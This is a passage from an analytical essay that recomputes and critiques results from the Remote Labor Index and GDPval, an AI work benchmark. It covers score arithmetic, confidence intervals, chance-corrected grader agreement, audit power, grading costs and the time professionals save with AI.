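The project counts are calculated from the published percentages. Scale AI states that it scores AI systems only on the 230 private projects, but the percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230. Manus's 2.5%, for example, would be 5.75 projects out of 230. So the scores seem to include the ten public projects, which could have been in a newer model's training data. Even if Fable 5 had passed all ten for that reason, it would still have completed 28 of the other 230, or 12%.

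The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports an initial score of 16.1% for Fable 5, an Anthropic model, slightly above the later 15.8%. The initial score covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. It is consistent with 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The later score implies that it passed about three of them.

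Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from changes in how the models were run. At launch, the team capped spending at $30 per project, and the AI systems used $2.34 on average. For the three newest models in the table, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. It allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied a computer with more than 30 professional applications, plus a powerful graphics processor for tasks that needed one. A second AI reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out.

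These changes make the test more realistic, since a company that wanted to automate a $600 job would be willing to spend $50 on it. But they also make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models, because the Center's results don't include an older model in the new set-up. Rerunning Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget and the reviewer would give a rough estimate.

Newer figures suggest another large jump. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), by industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, gave Fable 5.2's automation rate as 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe takes the numbers from comparisons that Anthropic published.

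The three percentages fit 99, 51 and 50 projects out of 240, so they look like results on the full set. Who graded them matters, because an AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried out gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. Until Scale AI or the Center confirms that human graders produced the 41.3% under the usual rules, it's best to treat it as provisional and the 15.8% as the latest score with a known method.

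### How much of a score is luck

Scale AI gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. Most readers would need one, because they want to know how an AI would do on similar work. Another 240 projects chosen in the same way would have given a somewhat different result, and another run on the same projects might have too, since each AI submits only one deliverable per project. Omitting the interval is defensible for readers who care only about how one run went on these 240 projects.

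Treating each project as an independent draw gives the intervals in the table. Those for Manus and Fable 5 are far from overlapping, so chance can't explain the rise. If the 41.3% for Fable 5.2 holds up, its interval is about 35% to 48%, which is also well separated from Fable 5's.

Smaller differences are less reliable. In the launch ranking, Manus came first with six projects, followed by Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 with five each and GPT-5 with four, so one or two lucky runs could have reversed the order.

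Comparing two AIs on the same projects is more precise than comparing their intervals, because only the projects that one passes and the other fails help show which is better. Scale AI's list doesn't include the number of these projects, but Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects in total and GPT-5.5 passed 15. The clearest result for Opus would be if it had passed everything GPT-5.5 did and five more. Even then, two equally good AIs would produce a 5–0 split in one direction or the other about 6% of the time, so the data can't establish at the usual 5% level that Opus 4.8 is better.

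Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is more secure. The evidence for it would be weakest if the two never succeeded on the same project, leaving 38 projects where only Fable succeeded and 20 where only Opus did. Even then, two equally good AIs would produce a split that uneven less than 3% of the time.

GDPval has more verdicts, but its error is harder to calculate because its 1,980 comparisons aren't independent. Each task and its human deliverable appear in nine of them. If all the comparisons were independent, Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would have a margin of about 2 points either way, and 50% would lie just outside it. If the nine comparisons for each task always agreed, there would be only 220 separate results, and the margin would be nearly 7 points. The true margin for the choice of tasks lies between these two, depending on how often graders of the same task agree.

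## How often graders agree and what the figures mean

Chance affects a GDPval score less when two graders of the same deliverable tend to reach the same verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues measured this agreement as a yardstick for their automated grader and found that it was 70.8%. Their formula gives half credit for near misses, so the figure doesn't mean that graders gave the same verdict on seven deliverables in ten. The formula also doesn't correct for the agreement that random voting would produce.

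### GDPval's 70.8%

The team turns each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> are two graders' numbers for the same AI deliverable, their agreement is

1 − |*H*<sub>1</sub> − *H*<sub>2</sub>|

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if one says win and the other says loss, and 0.5 if only one says tie. The team averages these scores over every pair of graders who judged a deliverable, then over all deliverables with at least two graders.

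Three graders make three pairs. If two graders prefer the AI's spreadsheet and the third prefers the professional's, only one pair agrees, so the spreadsheet's agreement score is one third. If there were no ties, this would be the lowest possible score, and an average of 70.8% would mean that all three graders agreed on about 56% of deliverables and split two to one on the other 44%.

To see how much of this random voting could produce, let *w*, *t* and *l* be the shares of wins, ties and losses. Two random votes clash outright with probability 2*wl*. One is a tie and the other isn't with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), which costs half a point. Agreement by chance is therefore

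1 − 2*wl* − *t*(1 − *t*)

With 40% wins, 8% ties and 52% losses, roughly Claude Opus 4.1's result at launch, this comes to 51%. The usual correction takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that graders could have achieved beyond chance:

(0.708 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) ≈ 0.40

A value of 0 means that graders agreed no more than random voters would, and 1 means that they always agreed.

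The 8% tie share is an assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard lists wins separately from wins plus ties, so subtraction gives the tie share for any model with both figures. But a different tie share couldn't raise the result much. Under this formula, chance agreement is at least 50% for any mix of verdicts, so 70.8% agreement gives a corrected value of at most 0.42.

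The 70.8% agreement could correspond to a value below 0.40 after correcting for chance, because it pools all the models, including weak ones. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. With 5% ties, graders voting at random in these proportions would agree about its work 75% of the time, more than the pooled 70.8%. Graders would need about 85% raw agreement on GPT-4o to reach a corrected 0.40. If the verdicts on all the models together were 30% wins, 8% ties and 62% losses, the pooled corrected value would be about 0.35.

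Pooling also gives graders credit for an easy distinction. Graders might know that GPT-4o's work is usually worse than a stronger model's but be unable to tell good work from bad within either model's output. If they voted at random at each model's usual frequencies, given above, their corrected agreement over both models together would still be about 0.10. The team already plots raw agreement by model, so it could avoid this problem by calculating a separate corrected value for each.

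The 70.8% figure also appears to leave out 12 of the 220 open tasks. The team calculated it alongside the automated grader's results and excluded tasks the grader couldn't handle, such as those that need internet access. Excluding them probably makes little difference to the figure.

### Why the team didn't correct for chance

Patwardhan and colleagues write that the standard chance-corrected statistics (Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha) are "less directly applicable" because GDPval's verdicts are ordered, with a tie between a loss and a win. The objection is fair for the plain versions of the two kappas, which treat a tie against a win as just as serious a disagreement as a loss against a win. Cohen's kappa also assumes that the same two people judge every item.

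Weighted kappas give partial credit for near misses, and Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that works when graders change or grades are missing. GDPval's formula is a weighted kappa with three evenly spaced verdicts, but without the correction for chance. To make that correction, the team needed only the overall frequencies of wins, ties and losses, which it already had.

Other researchers use these statistics for similar judgments. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 "skills", add-on packages for AI agents that do medical research. Their linearly weighted kappa, the kind that GDPval's formula leads to, was 0.27. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 for ratings, on a five-level scale, of how much work people delegated to an AI. That kappa is quadratic-weighted, which penalizes near misses less. The ratings matched exactly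 only half the time but never differed by more than one level.

### What 0.40 does to the launch result

A corrected value also helps narrow the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%, which could otherwise be from about 2 points to nearly 7. If verdicts on the same deliverable have a correlation of 0.40, verdicts on different deliverables for the same task presumably have a correlation between 0 and 0.40, since they share the human reference but not the AI's work. The margin is then between 3 and 4.5 points.

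The margin of error includes 50%, so the launch result can't show whether Claude was ahead of the professionals or behind them. AI deliverables were level or ahead in "just over half the tasks" according to the first version of the paper, and in "just under half" according to the conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues. The data are too imprecise to show which is right.

### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

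Mazeika and colleagues report that graders on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI deliverable was acceptable. Graders voting at random, with a 2.5% chance of passing each deliverable (the same as Manus's automation rate), would have agreed 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the actual graders did.

The real share of passes must have been a little higher. Every disagreement includes one pass vote, so 5.6% disagreement means that at least 2.8% of votes were passes. Above that minimum, the corrected value depends heavily on the exact share of pass votes, which the team doesn't report.

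| Share of votes that are passes | Agreement by chance | Corrected agreement | How often a second grader passes what the first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | about 0 | never |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

The final results suggest that the true value lies in the lower part of this table. The team tested six AI systems at launch, one of them in two set-ups, and 27 of the 1,680 deliverables (1.6%) passed. Two graders who both pass a deliverable form a majority, so this can have happened on at most about 1.6% of deliverables, unless the later hand check overturned many passes. Adding half of the 5.6% disagreement gives at most about 4.4% pass votes and a corrected agreement of at most about 0.33. On this estimate, the Remote Labor Index graders agreed no better than GDPval's, despite their much higher raw agreement.

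The estimate assumes that 94.4% is the share of grader pairs that gave the same pass-or-fail verdict, and that the team measured it on typical projects. Neither assumption is certain, and Mazeika and colleagues give no formula for the figure. They write that they revised the instructions and checked graders' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%, and that the final version of the instructions produced 94.4% agreement. Scale Labs, which hosts Scale AI's results page for the index, describes the 94.4% as "achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators".

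The 94.4% figure may mean that individual graders matched the majority 94.4% of the time, since a majority vote can't have an agreement rate. That would be a weaker result than 94.4% agreement between pairs of graders, because when three graders split two to one, two of the three match the majority but only one of the three pairs agrees. If 94.4% is agreement with the majority, graders split on about 17% of deliverables and any two of them agreed 89% of the time. If it is agreement between pairs, they split on about 8%. If it is the share of unanimous verdicts, they split on 5.6%. The raw votes would show which reading is correct.

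The 85% target is also easier to meet than it seems, because two graders who failed every project without opening a file would have agreed 100% of the time. The team therefore had to rely on its checks of individual graders to catch careless work.

### How lopsided verdicts inflate agreement

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the problem because it reports both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In the study, 45 scientists judged individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. When two scientists judged whether an AI reviewer's point had enough evidence behind it, they agreed 94.3% of the time, almost exactly the Remote Labor Index figure, but kappa was only 0.29. These two figures imply that random voting would have produced about 92% agreement. When one scientist gave the rarer verdict,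 the other agreed only about a third of the time.

Two sets of grades can also have similar raw agreement but different agreement after correcting for chance. The scientists agreed on whether a point was correct 84.7% of the time for human-written points and 87.6% for AI-written ones, but the chance-corrected figures (kappa) were 0.12 and 0.47.

Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. The judgments with a kappa of 0.29 have an AC1 of 0.94. The 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index would also give an AC1 of about 0.94 if 5% of votes were passes.

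AC1 is a reasonable choice for estimating how often a second opinion would change a typical verdict. But the automation rate counts the rare passes, and agreement that a corrupted video fails adds nothing to confidence in the six projects that Manus completed, so kappa is the better guide here. It would be better still to publish the last column of the table above, which readers can understand without statistical theory.

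### Comparing two AI deliverables

In the Remote Labor Index's other evaluation, graders choose between two AI deliverables or call a tie. Mazeika and colleagues report 56.9% agreement, against 33.0% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected value of 0.36. The 33.0% figure holds if graders use the three answers about equally often. If they call ties much more often, chance agreement is higher and the corrected value is lower.

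In only 5.9% of pairs, the two graders preferred opposite deliverables. In the remaining 37.2%, one grader called a tie and the other preferred one deliverable. GDPval's formula gives these cases half credit, which would raise the agreement rate from 56.9% to 75.5%, above GDPval's own 70.8%. Much of the apparent difference between the two evaluations therefore comes from how they score cases in which only one grader called a tie.

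Mazeika and colleagues conclude that graders are "directionally nearly always in agreement". This slightly overstates the result, because a tie has no direction. Among pairs in which both graders chose a side, at least 9% contradicted each other, and the share is higher if some of the 56.9% of pairs that agreed were shared ties. Frequent ties would also make contradictions rare even if the graders had no skill. If about two-thirds of votes were ties, random voters would contradict each other 5.9% of the time, the same rate as the graders.

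### Why agreement falls as AI work improves

Agreement on GDPval was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and that graders are less likely to prefer it. The first effect raises agreement because graders recognise the same real difference. The second would raise agreement even among people voting at random, as long as they rarely chose the model's work, as with GPT-4o.

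To model the first effect, suppose graders are equally careful, and each one's impression is the real difference in quality plus a personal error that depends on taste, attention and which page they read closely. If the real difference is twice the typical size of that error, each grader prefers the better deliverable 98% of the time and two graders agree 96% of the time. If the difference is half the typical error, each grader prefers the better one 69% of the time and they agree 57% of the time. With no real difference, they agree 50% of the time.

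*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) is an extreme case of low agreement. Experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without added skills. The skills improved the average quality rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the outputs, was −0.15. A share of variation can't be negative, but the estimate can be in small samples when the outputs are about equally good and the raters aren't consistent. The study rightly treats its ratings as descriptive. The low value partly reflects how similar the analyses were in quality, since experts like these might agree well about a mixture of excellent and terrible ones.

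Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on the Remote Labor Index to fall too, and proposed longer reviews as one remedy. The best system now passes about 16% of projects. If 16% of the votes on its work are passes, graders voting at random at that rate would agree 73% of the time. Graders with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41 would then have a raw agreement of about 84%. A fall in raw agreement from 94% to 84% would therefore not be evidence that grading had got worse. If raw agreement had stayed at 94.4%, the corrected value would be 0.79, a large improvement.

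On GDPval, raw agreement should be lowest when an AI wins about half its comparisons and rise as it wins more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for that model. If 8 points of that were ties, graders voting at random in those proportions would agree about 70% of the time, nearly as often as GDPval's human graders did at launch. A high agreement figure for a model this far ahead could therefore mean very little unless the frequencies of wins, ties and losses are also reported.

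### Whether 0.40 is low

People agree much more when they apply a written standard to a narrow question. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labeled sources using editorial standards they had not helped write. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for a second standard. Both figures are above the stated minimum of 0.67, which GDPval's figure of about 0.40 would not meet.

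But a label such as "government report" leaves less room for opinion than a choice between two marketing plans. Agreement on broader judgments is closer to GDPval's. The experts in *MedSkillAudit* agreed on the exact rank of only 37.3% of the skills, and their scores for the same skill differed by 13.8 points on average and 50.6 at most. The scientists who assessed peer reviews agreed about 60% of the time when they sorted correct points into three levels of significance, with kappas of 0.34 for human-written points and 0.22 for AI-written ones.

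An ICC on a continuous score and a kappa on three verdicts treat near misses differently, so these statistics aren't interchangeable. Still, an agreement figure of 0.40 looks ordinary for a broad professional judgment.

Graders can also disagree because they have different ideas of what the task requires. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with training in grading business school cases worked from the same case materials but used different rubrics. On one case, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. They were marking different things, so reading more carefully wouldn't have made their scores agree. GDPval graders also have some freedom in how they weigh accuracy against layout, which may be why about 23% of the ratings in a later review favoured GPT-5 deliverables that had originally lost.

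### Agreement and correctness

The rate at which graders agree doesn't by itself show how accurate their grades are. Graders can agree because they all missed the same wrong formula, and two editors who disagree about which of two sound articles is better may both have good reasons.

Where there is a correct verdict, disagreement sets an upper limit on accuracy, because when two graders contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GDPval's 70.8% agreement leaves 29.2% disagreement, so on its scoring scale the graders can't have been more than about 85% accurate on average. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 97% for the Remote Labor Index. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit, because graders can agree on a wrong answer every time.

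Training can raise agreement without making verdicts more accurate. GDPval's contributors could ask for clarification in office hours and Slack channels while grading, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, and the Remote Labor Index team kept revising its instructions until graders agreed more. Both are sensible ways to remove confusion, but graders can agree on a wrong verdict if they are following a bad rule. For example, if the rule were that any video shorter than requested must fail, graders would agree to fail a clip two seconds short that most clients would accept.

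### What the Remote Labor Index audits could detect

Mazeika and colleagues ran the only two published checks on whether Remote Labor Index verdicts were correct. They rechecked every pass and regraded 50 projects. The 5.8% upper limit on wrongly failed work is the rate at which a sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of containing no wrong failures (0.942<sup>50</sup> is about 0.05).

A more basic weakness than this wide limit is that the regrading barely tested whether graders wrongly fail acceptable work. At the pass rates of the time, 50 random deliverables would have contained about one acceptable one. The other 49 or so tested whether graders could recognise bad work, which was never in much doubt.

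If graders had wrongly failed half of the acceptable deliverables, the true acceptable share would have been 3.2%, with 1.6% passed and 1.6% wrongly failed. A random sample of 50 would have contained no wrongly failed deliverables about 45% of the time. So the audit could easily have found no such errors even if every automation rate should have been twice as high.

To bring the limit down to 0.5% with a larger random sample, the team would have to regrade about 600 deliverables and find no mistakes. It would take less work to regrade only the failed deliverables that at least one grader had passed, since at least one grader would probably have passed any acceptable work. At launch there were probably one or two hundred of these deliverables.

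The audit of passes was much more thorough. But the checkers knew that graders had already passed the work, and they presumably followed the same instructions, so they could have made the same mistakes. Together, the two audits were also more likely to lower the automation rate than to raise it. Rechecking every pass can only lower the rate, and the check that could have raised it covered too few acceptable deliverables to have much chance of doing so.

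Rechecking passes also takes more work now. Claude Fable 5 alone has 38 passes, compared with 27 for all the launch systems combined, and any defects in them are probably harder to find.

### What averaging repairs

With many grades, one person's bad day or unusual taste has little effect on the result. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared an AI system with human audiologists on simulated cases, without knowing which was which. The ICC for a single rater's overall scores was 0.57. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one, is

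*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For two raters this gives about 0.73. All four raters put the AI ahead on every dimension shown, and it stayed ahead whichever rater the researchers left out, so the result did not depend on any one person. By the same formula, GDPval's 0.40 for one grader becomes about 0.67 for the average of three.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of random mistakes, because in pairwise comparisons they pull the win-or-tie rate towards 50%. If graders make independent mistakes and there are no ties, 70.8% agreement corresponds to each grader being wrong about 18% of the time. An AI whose work is truly better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of comparisons, because graders would miss more of its wins than they would wrongly credit to it. One that is truly better on 30% would win about 37%. Collecting more votes would make the estimates of 76% and 37% more precise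 but wouldn't move them closer to 90% and 30%.

The real error rate must vary between models. If graders had made mistakes 18% of the time on GPT-4o, it would have won at least 18% of its comparisons even if all its work had been worse than the human work, but it won only 12.5%. This fits the finding that graders agree most about weak models.

Taking the majority of three graders would reduce the pull towards 50%, since two of them would have to make the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, the AI that is truly better on 90% of tasks would score about 83%. GDPval counts every vote separately, so its scores for the best models may understate their lead by the graders' own standards. The Remote Labor Index does use majorities, but far more projects fail than pass, so random mistakes would mostly turn failures into passes.

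Neither method helps with mistakes that graders share. If *s* is the typical size of the shared error and *r* now stands for the typical size of each grader's individual error, the typical error of an average over *n* graders is

√(*s*² + *r*²/*n*)

If graders share an error of 5 points and each also has an individual error of 10, one grader's score is typically off by 11.2 points, the average of four graders by 7.1 and the average of a hundred by 5.1. Adding more graders can't bring the error below 5, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. For example, if all four raters in the audiology study were too impressed by fluent explanations, the AI would still have come out ahead whichever rater the researchers left out.

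Graders from the same occupation are especially likely to share errors, because they have had similar training and look for similar signs of good work. Adding graders who would use the deliverable, such as concierges who would have to follow a booking procedure, might introduce different errors and reduce the shared error. To measure the shared error that remains, researchers would need deliverables whose defects they already knew.

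## How long grading takes and what it costs

Graders can find defects only in the parts of a deliverable they examine, so the time they spend limits what their verdict can cover. GDPval reports an average of over an hour per comparison, and 109 minutes for a grader's first sitting with a particular task, a figure taken from the software that monitored the grading. The first sitting presumably takes longer because the grader has to learn the brief and the input files. One sitting can also produce several comparisons, so the two figures are compatible.

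The professionals who wrote the tasks reported an average of 404 minutes of work per task, so a first review took about 27% as long as the job. These reports are less reliable than the monitored times. The appendix gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), which would lower the share to 19%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two averages.

Remote Labor Index reviews are much shorter, although the projects are longer.

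| Judgment | Average grading time | Requested limit | Average human working time | Grading as a share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, first time a grader meets a task | 109 minutes | none published | 404 minutes | 27% |
| Remote Labor Index, AI against human | 11.4 minutes | 20 minutes | 28.9 hours | 0.7% |
| Remote Labor Index, AI against AI | 17.4 minutes | 30 minutes | 28.9 hours | 1.0% |

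Checking work often takes far less time than making it. An animator may need days to make a clip that a grader can watch in a minute. The index's grading times still leave little room for close inspection. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), lists the earbud project at 60 hours of work. A grader who used the full 20 minutes would have had 20 seconds for each of those hours.

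The two averages for the index give an idea of how graders divided their time. Judging a second AI deliverable added six minutes. If judging the first also took about six minutes, graders spent only about five on the brief and the professional's work. Graders answered different questions in the two evaluations, so this is only a rough guide.

Mazeika and colleagues set limits of 20 and 30 minutes after preliminary testing in which those times were enough for nearly all projects. Most graders finished early and a few ran over. But graders can think they're finished when they have missed a defect, so this doesn't show that they had enough time to find everything. A better test would be to give a second group an hour to grade the same deliverables and count how many verdicts differed.

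### Why failures are quick to grade

Under the index's rules, graders stop and fail a deliverable at the first critical flaw, which saves a lot of time when most of the work is bad. A grader who finds a badly truncated video doesn't need to check the voice-over or the spelling. Passing a deliverable should take longer, because the grader has to check everything the client would care about.

Suppose a deliverable has ten files and the grader opens them one at a time, stopping at the first obvious critical flaw. If each file has a 50% chance of containing one, the grader opens two files on average. If the chance falls to 10%, the average rises to 6.5 files. The AI still fails 65% of such projects, but grading takes more than three times as long.

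This is why Mazeika and colleagues expected grading times to rise as AI work improved. Most of the increase should come from failures whose flaws are harder to find, because the larger number of passes adds little. If a pass takes the full 20 minutes and a failure about 11, an increase in passes from 3% to 16% of verdicts adds only about a minute to the average. The team doesn't publish separate times for passes and failures, though the time spent on passes would be more useful for judging how far to trust the automation rate.

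Graders who stop early also miss faults. A grader who stops at a corrupted file never sees the wrong dimensions in the floor plan next to it. The published shares of deliverables with each kind of fault are therefore probably too low for the faults that take longest to find.

No newer timings are available to test the prediction. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety said the benchmark was getting more expensive to score, and Scale AI calls manual grading so slow and expensive that it limits how often new systems can be tested. Neither says whether the 20-minute limit still applies, but the Center's examples suggest it should be longer. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier AI attempts, but a closer look showed crudely rounded prongs that a professional wouldn't have delivered.

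### What a full run costs

Neither team publishes the cost of grading one AI system, but their averages allow an estimate. The totals below are arithmetic.

Grading 240 projects for the Remote Labor Index, with three votes per project and 11.4 minutes per vote, would take about 137 hours. If a third grader voted only when the first two disagreed, as the paper's appendix describes, the total would be about 94 hours. The graders' pay is unpublished. At an assumed $50 an hour, 137 hours would cost about $6,800, or $28.50 per project.

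Grading GDPval costs far more. Patwardhan and colleagues value a 109-minute review at $86, based on median wages. At that price, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000 if each were reviewed separately. The real cost was probably lower, because graders could rank several models' deliverables together and didn't have to relearn a familiar task. If each separate review took one hour, the total would be about $94,000 at the same hourly rate. But median wages probably understate what experienced professionals charge.

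GDPval could save much of this money with little loss of precision. Three comparisons per task, one for each of the model's three attempts, would cost about $57,000 instead of $170,000. Based on the agreement estimates in the previous section, the margin of error on a score near 50% would widen from 3–4.5 points to about 4–5 points. Extra comparisons add little precision because they cover the same 220 tasks. The $113,000 saved would pay to have a second professional do each task, providing the missing human baseline.

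Later evaluations may already use fewer votes. Brand and Burnham note that the number of judges behind the newer GDPval and Remote Labor Index results has not been published. Without it, readers can't tell how much the grading cost or how much one grader's mistakes could affect the scores.

Grading on the index is cheap compared with the $150 that the Center for AI Safety now allows to produce the work for each Fable 5 project. At launch, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to generate, much less than the estimated $28.50 for grading it. At $50 an hour, $150 would pay three graders for an hour each. Many projects won't use the whole budget, but an evaluator who can spend that much on producing a deliverable can probably pay each grader for more than 11 minutes to examine it.

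If graders on the index spent 27% of the human working time on each review, as GDPval's graders did, one run would take about 5,600 hours and cost $280,000 at the same assumed rate. Costs like these are one reason people are interested in AI judges.

### Trying the AI once, then fixing the work

Patwardhan and colleagues also use the 109 minutes to estimate whether an AI would save a professional any time. In their "try once, then fix it" scenario, a professional gives the task to the AI, reviews the result, and does the whole job themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

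*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the AI's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the professional's working time, and *w* the AI's win rate, which here leaves out ties. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of its comparisons, so

*T* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional would have needed 404 minutes alone, so the speed-up with review and rework included is 404 / 360, or 1.12. If nobody checked or corrected the work, GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast as the professional.

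The AI saves time only if *T* is less than *H*. Rearranging gives

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H* = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

Trying a model first takes 113.5 minutes per attempt and saves 404 minutes with probability *w*, the model's win rate, so it saves time on average only if the win rate is above about 28%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, is barely above this break-even rate. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, is well below it, and a professional who tried it first would spend about an hour longer on average than one who did the job without it. If the true human time is 569 minutes, the break-even rate falls to 20%.

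The calculation multiplies the average win rate by the average working time. This overstates the saving because, in GDPval's own results, AI systems win less often on long tasks. To illustrate with invented win rates, if half the tasks take two hours and the AI wins 50% of them, while the other half take about 11.5 hours and it wins 28%, the averages are still 39% and 404 minutes. But accepted AI work saves 126 minutes per task instead of 158, and the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

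Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is (*M* + *R*) / *w*, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, a speed-up of 1.39. The break-even win rate is still 28%, because each new attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success as the first.

In practice, a failed attempt suggests that the task is hard for the AI, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. If GPT-5 had a 60% chance of success on half the tasks and an 18% chance on the rest, the average would still be 39%, but unlimited retries would take about 410 minutes, slightly longer than the professional would take working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the professional would also improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing the task, which would save time.

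The review time is uncertain too. A GDPval grader examines at least two deliverables and writes detailed reasons, which a professional checking one draft may not do. But the grader can compare the draft with finished human work, which makes omissions easier to notice, and isn't responsible for the result. If a real review took half as long as grading and was just as reliable, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.32.

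### When the reviewer misses bad work

In the formula, the professional redoes every deliverable that would have lost to the human one. This assumes that the reviewer recognises all of them. If the reviewer instead misses a share *m*, the expected time becomes

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*)*H*

With an assumed miss rate of 30%, GPT-5's expected time falls from 360 minutes to 286, and the speed-up appears to rise from 1.12 to 1.41. The reviewer has become less reliable, but the calculation shows a larger gain because it leaves out the cost of bad work that reaches the client. The share of deliverables that go out defective, if every losing deliverable counts as defective, is

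*m*(1 − *w*) = 0.30 × 0.61 ≈ 18%

A reviewer who approved everything would get a speed-up of about 3.6 times, but 61% of the deliverables would be defective. Later sections cover experiments that measure how often reviewers actually miss defects.

Each time a professional fails to catch a bad deliverable, they avoid 404 minutes of rework, worth about $361. The business is better off only if the consequences cost less than that. A weak paragraph in an internal memo may cost nothing, but a wrong figure in a bid could cost thousands of dollars. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't capture catastrophic mistakes, which can cost far more than the work itself.

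Reviewers can also reject good work. If they wrongly reject a share *f* of the AI's winning deliverables, the professional redoes those too, which adds *fwH* to the expected time. If reviewers missed no defects, wrongly rejecting 28% of the winning deliverables would eliminate GPT-5's entire time saving. That rate is plausible for strict reviewers, since maintainers in METR's study of merged code rejected 32% of human patches that their projects had already accepted.

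Review time and miss rate also depend on each other. A professional could cut *R* to the 11.4 minutes that graders spend on the Remote Labor Index, but would probably miss more errors in a long spreadsheet or contract. Comparisons between ways of using AI therefore need to include the quality of the final work as well as the time it took.

### Losing work that is still usable

The 18% figure is too high if "defective" means unfit for use. In the later review by other graders, about 29% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing work were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the same share applies to the 61% of deliverables that didn't win, about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use before any review. A reviewer who missed 30% of those would let through about 5% of all deliverables in unfit condition.

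These estimates are rough. The 61% includes some ties, which the second group of graders didn't review. Some winning deliverables may also contain serious errors that the graders missed or thought less important than the faults in the human's work.

The formula also counts a complete redo whenever the AI loses, even if the professional could repair the draft. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR manually reviewed 15 code changes by AI agents and found none ready to merge. It estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the automated tests. METR didn't time actual repairs, and the estimates don't transfer directly to legal or design work. But they show that work can fail a strict standard and still need only a limited repair.

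After GPT-5's run and the review, about 290 of the professional's 404 minutes on a GDPval task remain for repairs. If repairs never take longer than that, GPT-5's drafts save time even when every one needs fixing. Some repairs will take longer, especially when the AI has misunderstood the request and the whole structure is wrong.

The table applies each change separately to GPT-5's result. Only the first row is a published estimate.

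| Assumption | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formula | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| Human work takes 569 minutes, not 404 | 461 minutes | 1.24 |
| Reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of winning work | 407 minutes | 0.99 |
| Reviewer misses 30% of losing work | 286 minutes | 1.41 |
| Repairs take half as long as the original job | 237 minutes | 1.71 |
| Professional redoes only bad or catastrophic work | 185 minutes | 2.18 |

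The published 1.12 is therefore a weak guide to how much time AI saves. It is probably too low for work that only needs to be adequate and is easy to fix. Where mistakes are expensive and hard to find, using AI could result in an overall loss even if the figure for time saved is correct.

### Recorded times for professionals using AI

A more direct approach is to record how long professionals take with and without AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares such records for the 220 open GDPval tasks. One group of experts worked without AI, and other people did the tasks with Anthropic's Claude through its ordinary chat interface. The second group's recorded time includes writing prompts, waiting for answers, and reviewing and correcting the results.

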